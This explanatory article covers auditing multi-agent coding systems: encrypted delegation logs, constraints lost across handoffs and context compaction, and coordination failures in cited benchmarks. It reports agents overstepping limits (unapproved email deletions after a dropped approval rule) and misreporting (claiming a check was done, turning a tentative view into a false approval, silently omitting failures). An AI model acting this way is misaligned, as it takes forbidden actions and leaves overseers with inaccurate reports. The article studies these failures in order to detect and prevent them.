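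A more limited form of access could serve both sides better. The developer has the ciphertext and OpenAI has the key, so a developer investigating a fault could send back one message and ask OpenAI to decrypt it. OpenAI could verify the customer's identity and limit the number of requests, which would make it hard to collect training data in bulk. OpenAI wouldn't have to store plain text, but it would have to keep old keys for as long as customers might need them. The multi-agent guide doesn't describe such a service. Vaughan notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its compliance platform for enterprise customers keeps readable copies.

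### Whether EU law requires readable messages

Vaughan argues that encrypted delegation may put companies in breach of the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 requires automatic logging. He gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), Vaughan checks Codex's local records against a list of requirements. The records meet those for timestamps and for storage of at least six months, but they fail the one for the chain of instructions from parent agent to child agent, because nobody outside OpenAI can read it.

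Article 12 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and most coding tools aren't high-risk. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their intended use. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Writing software isn't a listed purpose, so Article 12 doesn't require the company with the login feature to log the messages between its subagents.

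Vaughan is particularly concerned about banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, but a coding tool isn't high-risk just because a regulated business uses it. If a bank uses Codex to write a credit-scoring system, Article 12 applies to the credit-scoring system. The bank may still want the agents' messages because the Act requires technical documentation of how a high-risk system was developed. This could change if the coding agents became part of the high-risk system, for example by rewriting its scoring rules while it was in use.

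Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 is less specific than Vaughan's list. It requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. It doesn't mention instructions between agents or require a readable chain from input to output. A regulator could still decide that a log of ciphertext doesn't let anyone identify risks, so a company that builds a high-risk system on encrypted delegation would be taking a legal risk.

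The August date comes from the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for those on the list of uses. A company that runs such a system should take its deadline from the current official text rather than the countdown in Vaughan's posts.

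## How instructions change from one agent to the next

The more often instructions change between agents, the more an auditor loses when the messages are unreadable. Instruction drift is a change in what an instruction requires as agents restate it. The user wrote "do not change the database schema until the migration test passes". If the server subagent receives "avoid schema changes for now", the topic is the same, but the ban has become advice with no specified end.

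### What small losses add up to

Even a small chance of losing a constraint at each hop adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each hop with its meaning intact. Its chance of surviving four hops is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the user set ten constraints and their survival is independent, the chance that all ten survive four hops is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. One model writes all ten constraints into one message, so a summary can drop several together. If each hop had the same 95% chance of keeping all ten and otherwise lost all ten, the whole set would survive four hops 81% of the time. Losses at different hops are also related, since a vaguely worded constraint is at risk every time an agent restates it. A lost constraint can come back if a later agent reads it in the project's instruction file. To get a realistic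 estimate, an operator has to measure both how often agents lose constraints and whether they lose them in groups.

Some loss at handoffs may be worth accepting. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, multiply success rates in the same way, and acknowledge that real steps aren't independent. They compare a single agent, which makes more mistakes as its context fills up, with a chain of fresh agents, which loses something at each handoff. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. If each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%, handing over after every transaction beats using a single agent once the ledger has 22 transactions. If the loss is about 5%, the ledger needs 52. Handing over less often works better still, and at a 2% loss it is best for each agent to handle four or five transactions. When Anchan and Sen measured both effects for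 one model on a real ledger task, they predicted that splitting the work would start to do better at 10 steps. It did better at the three lengths they tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps.

A coding run usually has few hops, but an agent can also lose instructions without sending a message, when the harness compacts its context into a summary. In *TraceLab* (2026), 9.7% of coding sessions went through at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. The harness can therefore rewrite a constraint several times in the orchestrator's context before the orchestrator delegates any work.

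### Which instructions disappear first

Prohibitions appear more likely than goals to be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines real sessions between developers and coding agents, in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its files, but a rule that the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. For example, an agent can tell from the code what remains of a half-finished login feature, but nothing in the repository records the user's ban on adding a column to the schema.

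An operator who judges a coding system only by finished tasks can miss the loss. In the same study, forcing models with million-token contexts to compact early barely changed their benchmark scores.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that had to clean up an email inbox and get the user's approval before deleting anything. In 100 sessions, it made no unapproved deletions before compaction. After compaction, it made unapproved deletions in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the approval rule. When the researchers restated the rule in the next user message, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13. In those 13, the agent broke the rule even though it was in its context, so finding a constraint in a log doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

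Some harnesses avoid part of this loss by keeping the user's words. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, describes how Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back into the context beside the summary. When an orchestrator delegates a task, a harness could likewise attach the user's request to the orchestrator's message.

Before coding agents delegated much work, researchers studied this kind of change with experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that biases negligible in one output could build up along a chain and pull texts towards a common tone or length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mostly used chains of translations. It found that longer chains distorted texts more, and that prompts telling models to stay close to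 the original reduced the distortion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment with a chain of 15 agents but removed the instruction to be accurate, and the message drifted significantly faster.

Those experiments measured properties of a whole text, such as its tone or its similarity to the original. A message can score well on similarity and still lose the word that made a rule binding. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for this narrower failure, in which a rule still appears in a prompt or summary but no longer constrains what the agents do. Its coding examples include rules about which files agents may edit and which tests they must leave intact.

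### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* tests that failure directly. Its tasks are invented office requests, such as sharing a restricted document or exporting customer data. In each one, something forbids the obvious action for the time being, usually a missing approval. The researchers call this a blocker and describe it with four fields, which also fit the schema ban:

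| Field | Meaning | For the schema ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The action is forbidden for now | Do not change the schema |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | The migration test passes |
| Owner | Who can resolve the matter | The user |
| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Store expiry times in the existing session record |

In each run, a reviewer with all the information identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, and an executor, which saw the handoff but not the full policy, chose an action from a list. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later loss came from the handoff or the executor. The researchers separately scored whether the handoff still made the action conditional on resolving the blocker and whether the executor chose a forbidden action.

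| How the model wrote the handoff | Weakened the blocker | Led to a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the blocker directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
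| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A handoff could count as weakened if it turned a requirement into a caveat or left out a field. The 97.2% for multihop compression includes more than minor omissions, since 86.1% of those handoffs lost or weakened the stop status itself. Leaving the approval to the next agent damaged fewer handoffs but led to about twice as many forbidden actions. In the login example, the orchestrator might write "check whether the schema is ready before adding columns", which the server subagent could read as permission to use its own judgment.

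The researchers then tried two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each handoff through two executor setups. Without repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs and recognised the blocker in 6.2%. Restoring all four fields cut forbidden actions to 0% and raised recognition of the blocker to 99.2%.

The stop status was the most important field for preventing forbidden actions. When every field except the stop status was restored, the rate of forbidden actions was 7.0%, but leaving out any other single field produced none. In a separate comparison with freshly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. A prerequisite such as "The migration test has not passed" states a fact about the project, and an agent might not infer from it that it must leave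 the schema alone. The other fields still matter later in a run, because a server subagent that knew only that schema changes were forbidden would obey the ban but wouldn't know when it ended.

The other remedy left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, and stricter prompts brought them to 0%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. An operator who looked only at the final action would think the system was working, but a later agent that used the same handoff without the check would be working from damaged instructions. A permission rule on `db/` has the same limitation. It would stop the server subagent from editing the schema early, but a subagent that plans the deployment from the same faulty message could still schedule the new column for the wrong day.

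These percentages aren't error rates for coding systems, because the tasks were synthetic and the executor chose from a list of actions instead of using real tools. The executor was also instructed to trust the handoff and not to let a mere caveat stop it, which must account for some of the forbidden actions. In the multihop condition, a single model response contained all the imagined stages, so no separate agents passed the message along. The versions with more hops also used different wording and fields, so the loss per hop can't be calculated. Small runs in two ordinary agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, gave similar results, and multihop compression weakened the blocker in all 16.

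The share of blockers weakened varied widely by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning weakened 70.4% across all conditions, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning weakened 2.9% in a smaller set of runs. Newer models may weaken even fewer. The difference between repairing a message and only containing its effects doesn't depend on the exact rates.

### Findings that no agent has worked out yet

The schema ban exists before any work is delegated, so an agent only has to copy it correctly. But coding agents discover much of what they pass on as they work. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies how well agents pass on what they have learned.

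Liu built 56 small text programs, called worlds, each with hidden rules. One shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the settings the dials need, one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but nothing on the screen explains this. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a fatal rule or runs out of moves, and it earns up to five marks. Each attempt uses a different layout, so an agent has to pass on the rules rather than a list of keys to press.

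The rules fit in a short note. When Liu gave the weakest model tested a note of at most 300 characters written by the designer, the model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without the note. So if an agent's own note of the same length fails, lack of space can't be the only reason.

Liu compared four ways of playing eight attempts in a row:

| Arrangement | What the player receives | What the writer of each note can read |
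|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its whole history | There are no notes |
| Eight agents, full record | The record of every earlier attempt | There are no notes |
| Eight agents, notes from the record | A 300-character note | The record of every attempt so far |
| Eight agents, notes from notes | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own attempt |

The last arrangement resembles a chain of subagents that each brief the next. All six models did worse in it than alone. Over the last four attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 marks as a single agent and 3.77 in the chain. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended at about the level a single agent reached after four attempts, and the other two ended lower. Between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from experience was not passed on through the notes.

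Each arrangement differs from its neighbour in one respect, so Liu could split the loss into parts. If *M*, *F*, *C* and *R* are the average marks for the four arrangements, from top to bottom, then:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first difference is the cost of changing agents, the next is the cost of compressing the record once, and the last is the cost of writing each note from the previous note. Liu measured all three on the ten worlds where each model lost the most:

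| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share of the loss from repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing agents caused little or no loss, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the single agent. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. In the worlds with the largest losses, these models recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when the agent writing the summary could read the full record, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 61%.

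Letting the writer read the full record helped more than giving it better instructions. Liu asked Sol to keep a structured ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. On the ten hardest-hit worlds, with a limit of 300 characters, the chain scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with ordinary notes. With 600 characters, it scored 1.95 with the ledger and 2.48 with ordinary notes. Letting the writer read the full record raised the score to 3.47 within 300 characters. Ordinary notes of 1,500 characters reached 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

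The notes help explain the result. The agents were fairly good at keeping a conclusion but poor at reaching one that needed evidence from several attempts. Once Sol had written down a correct fact, the next note contained it 89% of the time, compared with 87% for Astra. A missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. If every hop were independent, a correct fact would remain after four hops 63% of the time for Sol and 57% for Astra. Both rates are well below the 81% in the invented example, though these notes were much shorter than most delegation messages.

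The same thing could happen with a harder version of the login fault. Suppose someone has fixed the time unit, but a few users still lose their sessions early because the clocks on two servers differ by ten minutes. One subagent reproduces an early logout and writes "session ended after 20 minutes". The next can't reproduce it and writes "works as expected". Neither mentions which server created the session and which one checked it, because neither has reason to think this matters. A third subagent could find the pattern by comparing the two sets of command records, but not from the notes alone. A field named "cause" wouldn't have helped, since neither of the first two subagents knew the cause.

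Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering. Real code also preserves a lot of evidence that a toy world doesn't. In the takeover experiment by KC and Budathoki, every successor had the repository and the original task to work from. The loss depends on difficulty. The chain lost only 0.03 marks in worlds that Sol could solve alone within two attempts, but 1.01 marks in worlds that Sol needed more than four attempts to solve or failed to solve. A subagent that looks up a function's name can safely return one sentence. The full record is most useful when several subagents are working on a bug that none of them has explained.

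### How a tentative opinion became an approval

Agents can also make a claim stronger as they pass it on. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated several kinds of office work, including a sales team handling a customer's request for an 18% discount. A finance manager says the numbers look acceptable but is giving only a personal view. The pricing committee, which has to approve the discount, hasn't seen the request. Six agents then turn the discussion into a summary, a customer record, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. Only the first agent reads the original discussion.

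The researchers ran this 150 times with ten models. Of the 146 first summaries that they could assess, 137 (93.8%) omitted the manager's qualification that this was a personal view. Other details were usually kept accurately. For example, the scope of the discount was wrong in at most 3.3% of the documents at any stage. In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

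The false claim that the committee had made a decision seldom appeared in the first summary. It started most often in the customer record, where it first appeared in 41 runs. The record had a status field with four possible values, none of which meant "one manager is in favour and the committee hasn't been asked". The agent had to pick one, and the 200-character limit on the note field left little room to explain.

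Adding four fields to the customer record didn't solve the problem. With the added fields, 12 of 30 runs ended with a false email to the customer, compared with 9 of 30 with the original record. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents that see completed approval fields may assume somebody has done the review.

When an agent had to combine a customer record and a summary that disagreed, it also tended to choose the version that committed the company further. It did so in 41 of 50 such runs and never reported the contradiction. Telling it to prefer the more cautious version cut the runs that ended with a false email from 9 to 5 out of 30, without reducing the number of emails sent. In 60 of the 96 runs that showed a sign of drift, later agents caught errors before they reached the customer. An audit of only the emails would have missed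 these errors.

The schema ban is vulnerable to the same error because a report can lift it. Suppose a subagent runs the migration test on a small sample and reports "the migration looks fine so far". The harness's status field for the test allows only "passed", "failed" or "not run". The orchestrator picks "passed", and the server subagent adds the column. The user's instruction reached the server subagent word for word, but the claim that its condition had been met was wrong. The status field needs a value such as "partly run", or better, the harness should fill in the field from the command record.

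### Where the harness loses information

Models aren't responsible for every loss between agents. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, trace information through a system that diagnoses faults from records of activity in the Linux kernel. They identify five boundaries at which the harness decides what goes on to the next step:

| Boundary | What can go wrong | What the researchers found |
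|---|---|---|
| From a tool's output to the text the model receives | The harness cuts long results | It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results and left every one as broken JSON |
| From that text to the agent's work | The agent reaches its step limit | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit |
| From the work to the history the agent keeps | Dropping old turns loses evidence, and keeping them is expensive | Raising the history limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters took a run from 303,000 tokens to 545,000 |
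| From that history to the handoff | The agent doesn't pass on what it found | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
| From the handoff to later runs | The system forgets everything | The researchers chose this so that runs would be independent |

The harness kept only the beginning of each long result and cut whatever came near the end. In one kind of shortened result, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. Two of the seven agent frameworks the researchers surveyed make similar cuts. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters.

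In a controlled experiment, the agent usually compensated for the cuts. It found the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with them and 14 of 15 without, but its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68 with the cuts. On a larger record from a production system, it named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in none of 5 with the cuts. The researchers studied one harness and one model, and did not establish how much the cuts reduce accuracy in general.

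Cutting tool output in the wrong place could cause serious problems for the schema ban. Test programs often print failures at the end of a long output. If the harness passes on only the first part, the server subagent may see a page of successful checks and conclude that the migration test passed. Its report would accurately describe the text it received. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a run log records what a tool delivered, not what it produced, so an auditor can't find this loss in the log. If the harness stored the full output separately, with its length and the command's exit code, an auditor could see what was missing.

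The 98 silent workers present a different problem, because passing on a finding was voluntary in that system and whoever read the results took silence to mean there was nothing to find. A worker may also be silent because it ran out of steps. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, a subagent couldn't open a web page because the site didn't allow automated visitors. It didn't report the failure, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If the orchestrator asks a subagent to look for problems with the migration and hears nothing back, it needs to know whether the subagent finished looking.

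### Fields for constraints and the full record for findings

Structured messages had different effects across the experiments. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* reports that restoring four fields eliminated forbidden actions, while Liu found that a structured ledger changed little, and more fields may have done harm in the sales workflow. The results differ because of what the writers knew and whether the fields could express it. The office reviewer had already identified the blocker, and the researchers filled in the fields from an answer key. Liu's writers often had no correct answer to put in the ledger. The sales agents had the right information at first but had to put it in fields that couldn't express it.

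A field can therefore preserve a constraint that someone has already stated, if it can hold the true value, but it can't supply a finding that nobody has made. The schema ban should be recorded in fields, alongside the user's exact words. Investigating the unexplained early logouts requires the record of what each subagent tried, because nobody can predict which detail will matter.

In both cases, an agent writing a new message should work from the original source rather than the latest version of it. If the server subagent delegates part of its work, it should copy the ban from the user's request, not from the orchestrator's version. If a third subagent takes over the logout bug, whoever briefs it should reread the earlier command records before writing the summary. Rereading the records at each handoff uses more tokens, but the new subagent's own context stays short.

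### What to log and compare at each hop

Suppose the server subagent starts a storage subagent, which in turn starts another to write the code. The user's ban could change as follows:

| From and to | Wording | Is the change forbidden? | What lifts the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | "Do not change the database schema until the migration test passes." | Yes | The test passes |
| Orchestrator to server | "Leave the schema alone until the migration test passes. Use the existing session record for now." | Yes | The test passes |
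| Server to storage | "Avoid schema changes while the migration test is running." | It is now advice | The test ends, even if it fails |
| Storage to coder | "Schema changes are part of the migration work." | No | Nothing, because there is no ban |

An auditor should compare each message with the one before it to see which agent made a change, and with the user's request to see how far the meaning has moved. The second comparison matters when each change is small enough to look harmless. In this run, the orchestrator passed the ban on correctly and added a fallback, but the server subagent weakened the ban and the storage subagent removed it.

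The full message record already covers the text as sent and as delivered, and the recipient's later tool calls. For these comparisons, the harness would also need to log the following at each hop:

1. **The user's exact words**, with the ID of the message they came from. The harness can attach them to every delegation that the constraint covers.
2. **What the sender had in its context** when it wrote the message, including the text before and after any compaction. In OpenHands, another coding agent, delegation passes through the same stream of events as every other action, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). The history therefore captures it automatically, but the system can condense it along with everything else, so the original needs a separate copy.
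3. **The four fields for each constraint**, and the evidence for any change to them. Once the migration test passes, an agent that writes "you may now change the schema" is following the user's instruction, and a log without the test result would make this look like drift.
4. **How the recipient finished.** "Found nothing", "reached the step limit" and "could not open the file" should be different values.

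In the simplest comparison, software checks whether the user's sentence appears unchanged in the message. If the message only paraphrases it, a model can compare the four fields. Model judges seem reasonably consistent at this. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, five of them assessed 240 handoffs without knowing how each one had been produced, and any two agreed about 95% of the time on whether the handoff still restricted the next agent. But the judges' majority matched the study's automatic checker in only 65% of cases on who had the authority to resolve the blocker, so a person should check that field when it matters.

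The auditor should record the state of the message separately from what the agent did, as that study did. For the schema ban there are four possible results:

| | The subagent left the schema alone | The subagent changed it early |
|---|---|---|
| The ban arrived intact | Nothing to fix | The subagent broke the rule, so add a permission rule on `db/` |
| The ban arrived weakened or not at all | Correct the message before another agent uses it | Correct the message, then rerun the step to test whether the wording caused the change |

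A check of the finished code would probably miss the lower left result. The problem also takes the least work to correct at this point, because no agent has acted on the faulty message yet.

The ban's current status should be stored in one place. Ma and colleagues repaired the sales workflow by adding a check before each email, but 3 of 20 new runs still ended with a false statement. Some agents overwrote a real decision with an old summary, and others recorded an approval that didn't exist. The researchers concluded that the workflow needed a single authoritative, versioned record of the decision. In the login example, the harness could keep such a record for the schema ban and mark the ban "lifted" only when `test_migration` finishes with a passing exit code on the full data. Agents could still describe the ban to each other in their own words, but a subagent about to edit `db/` would read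 the ban's status from the record.

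## When subagents work from different assumptions

An auditor can trace the schema ban from message to message and find where its wording changed, but cannot trace the time unit in the login example this way because no message mentioned one. Each subagent used the unit that suited its own code, and each choice was reasonable on its own.

This is a divergent assumption, where two agents fill the same gap in their instructions differently and neither says so. Unlike drift, it can happen even when every message matches the one it came from. Cognition's Flappy Bird subagents did this when they picked clashing art styles. The login request also doesn't specify whether the 30 minutes run from the login or from the user's last click, or what the browser should do if the server sends no lifetime. Most gaps do no harm, because the agents happen to fill them the same way or only one agent's code depends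 on the answer.

### Two agents adding features to the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pairs of coding agents avoid such clashes. The researchers prepared 199 small features, averaging 52 changed lines, for 12 open-source libraries, and paired features of the same library to make 652 tasks. They confirmed that the features in each pair are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes the tests for both. But the paired features usually involve the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflict when merged.

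Each run has four stages:

1. Each agent receives the description of its own feature and a separate copy of the code. It can't see its partner's description or files.
2. The agents work at the same time and can message each other in ordinary prose. A message enters the recipient's context at its next step.
3. Software merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary git merge fails, it tries keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, then calls a small model trained to clear up trivial conflicts.
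4. The software runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if both sets pass.

For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks alone (48%) and 183 in pairs (28%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone (47%) and 168 in pairs (26%). The paper gives the paired success rate as about 25%, roughly half the solo rate. Three weaker models also did worse in pairs. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

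### What the agents wrote to each other

The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. Messaging made almost no difference to the results. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

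Messages reduced merge conflicts. With only an ordinary git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks when they could send messages and 13.9% when they couldn't. Across the study, when one agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% of other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated where to edit but neglected what the code should do. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it told agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact file paths and line ranges but didn't ask them to agree on values or behaviour. The researchers report that repeatedly revising the prompt in response to failures brought only marginal gains.

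One failed task, which closely resembles the login fault, involved a function in the Jinja library that sorts items into groups. One agent had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups and should be off by default. The other had to add a setting that reverses the order. Both settings belong in the same function definition, so the agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mainly about who would edit which lines. The second agent added both settings to avoid a conflict, then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had the correct default in its own code but didn't notice the difference, and the task failed.

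The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner weren't carrying it out | 42% | Both agents announced their changes to `prompts.py`, but the first wrote its part as though the second agent's code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it |
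| Communication: the agents fail to exchange what they need | 26% | An agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?", got no answer, and both carried on |

In the largest group of faults, the messages already contained the necessary information, but no agent used it. An auditor with the log could find many of these faults by comparing the two agents' plans.

The study may undercount faults that leave no trace in the messages. The researchers labeled a symptom as a coordination failure only when they found evidence in the agents' conversation, and otherwise treated it as a coding error. They consulted these labels when assigning causes. A fault like the login one, where no message mentions the unit, could therefore count as one agent's mistake.

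### Results with 2026 models

In June, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) still presented the original finding as a critical gap in what AI can do. Results with newer models are mixed. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports CooperBench scores for GPT-5.5 on the full set and for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. The table compares these scores with the original results.

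| Model | Tasks | One agent | Two equal partners | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 652 | 48.3% | 28.1% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 652 | 47.1% | 25.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 652 | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 55.3% | 27.7% | 59.6% |

The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 5 with GPT-5.5, but with Claude Opus 4.6, two partners still succeeded half as often as one agent. The model may not explain all of the improvement, because the setups differ and the GPT-5.5 partners could use git as well as messages. None of these models is from the newest generation, and the gap could be even smaller for models that are.

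The last column matters more for coding systems with an orchestrator. The GPT-5.5 teams, which had a lead agent and a shared task record and notepad, did better than a single agent. The Claude Opus 4.6 pairs had no lead but used Relic, the researchers' own system, in which agents propose working rules and software enforces them. The pairs solved 28 of the 47 tasks and a single agent solved 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

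*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the way an orchestrator delegates. A planner read the full requirements and briefed an executor, which edited the code without seeing the requirements. A verifier then approved or rejected the result. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8% of tasks as a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working as a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. Teamwork tended to raise scores where a single agent did badly and lower them where it already did well.

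Larger teams may also be less of a problem for strong models now. In *CoCoBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew from two to four agents, while weaker models got worse. The benchmark tests planning by agents in a physical or simulated space, so it's only indirect evidence about coding.

### Delegations that agents left out or got wrong

CooperBench gives each agent its task at the start, so it can't show what happens when an agent has to decide what to delegate. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could use only its own department's tools, plus some shared ones such as email, and had to delegate the rest of the work. The 300 tasks included support tickets, staff records, purchase approvals and some changes to code. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,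 completed 62.0% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7% and GPT-5.4 completed 42.3%.

The researchers describe three ways in which delegation failed:

- **The agent didn't delegate.** Agents in several departments skipped a required handoff to the specialist for email and meetings, often because they tried to do the work themselves.
- **The message contained too little information.** An agent asked a colleague to work on a help article but didn't send the text. The colleague asked for it, and the sender's process ended without supplying it.
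- **The agent delegated in the wrong order.** An agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch (a separate line of changes in git) that didn't exist yet. It created the branch afterwards but never repeated the request.

Yu and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred. All three failures could happen in the login task. The orchestrator might never ask any subagent to run the migration test, might ask for a logout timer without giving the unit, or might ask for the new column before the test has passed.

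The judges in this benchmark could identify a missing delegation because they had a reference list of the steps each agent should take. An operator investigating a real coding run has no such list.

### What an auditor can see of an unsent message

Silence between two agents is weak evidence that a message was missed, because in a run with six agents, most pairs may never need to write to each other. An unsent message also leaves no record, so the auditor needs some other record that shows a message was necessary.

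The best record of the assumptions behind the login fault is the subagents' own tests. The server subagent's test expects 1800 for a 30-minute session, which implies seconds. The client subagent's test gives the timer 1,800,000 and expects a logout after 30 minutes, which implies milliseconds. Neither subagent described its assumption in a message, but an auditor who searches the code for `session_lifetime` will find both values.

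The record of which files the client subagent opened also helps. If the subagent read the finished server code before writing the timer, it had the unit in its context and made a coding error. If the server code didn't exist yet, the subagent could have learned the unit only from a message. The table shows where to look for several kinds of omission.

| What went wrong | What the messages show | What else the auditor needs |
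|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned the unit | Nothing | The values in the two subagents' tests |
| Each subagent told the orchestrator a different unit | Two reports that contradict each other | Nothing |
| A subagent asked for the unit and got no answer | A question without a reply | The recipient's status, in case it had already stopped |
| The orchestrator didn't delegate the migration test | No message about the test | The user's request, which mentions it |
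| The orchestrator delegated the new column too early | A delegation with a time | The time at which the test passed |

A clean merge is not evidence that the agents agreed. In one CooperBench task, two agents decided that one would correct a photograph's rotation and the other would then crop it. Both said there would be no conflict, and git found none. The merged code cropped the photograph but never corrected the rotation.

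It's often unclear which agent to blame for an omission. Here, the orchestrator could have specified seconds, and either subagent could have asked which unit to use. It's more useful to identify the change that would have prevented the fault with the least effort. In this case, the orchestrator could have added one sentence stating the unit to both delegation messages.

### Stating assumptions and comparing them

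The most direct remedy is to have every agent write down its assumptions. The orchestrator includes the ones it knows about in each delegation, and each subagent replies with its own before writing any code. These can go in the "assumptions about interfaces" field of a message schema.

An agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. The client subagent may not think to mention milliseconds, since its timer can't use anything else. A checklist helps, and developers can build one from past faults, covering units, default values, data types, the order of operations, and what happens when a value is missing. Asking for an example may work better. A subagent that has to write "for a 30-minute session I expect to receive 1800000" reveals that it expects milliseconds, even if it never considered units.

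Stating an assumption doesn't mean the recipient will use it. Kim and colleagues checked how many of the specification's important terms the agents passed on. On average, 79% appeared in what the planner wrote, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The second figure is a minimum, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.

The harness can therefore compare the statements before work starts. If the server subagent writes "seconds" and the client subagent writes "milliseconds" for the same field, ordinary software can find the conflict and return it to the orchestrator. The same check would have found the two defaults in the Jinja task. It might also prevent many of CooperBench's expectation failures, since the plans were already in the messages.

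Like any validator, the comparison can't verify that the code matches the statement, so it doesn't catch commitment failures. It also misses assumptions that both subagents share. If both count the 30 minutes from login but the user meant 30 minutes of inactivity, their statements will agree and the feature will still log people out while they're working.

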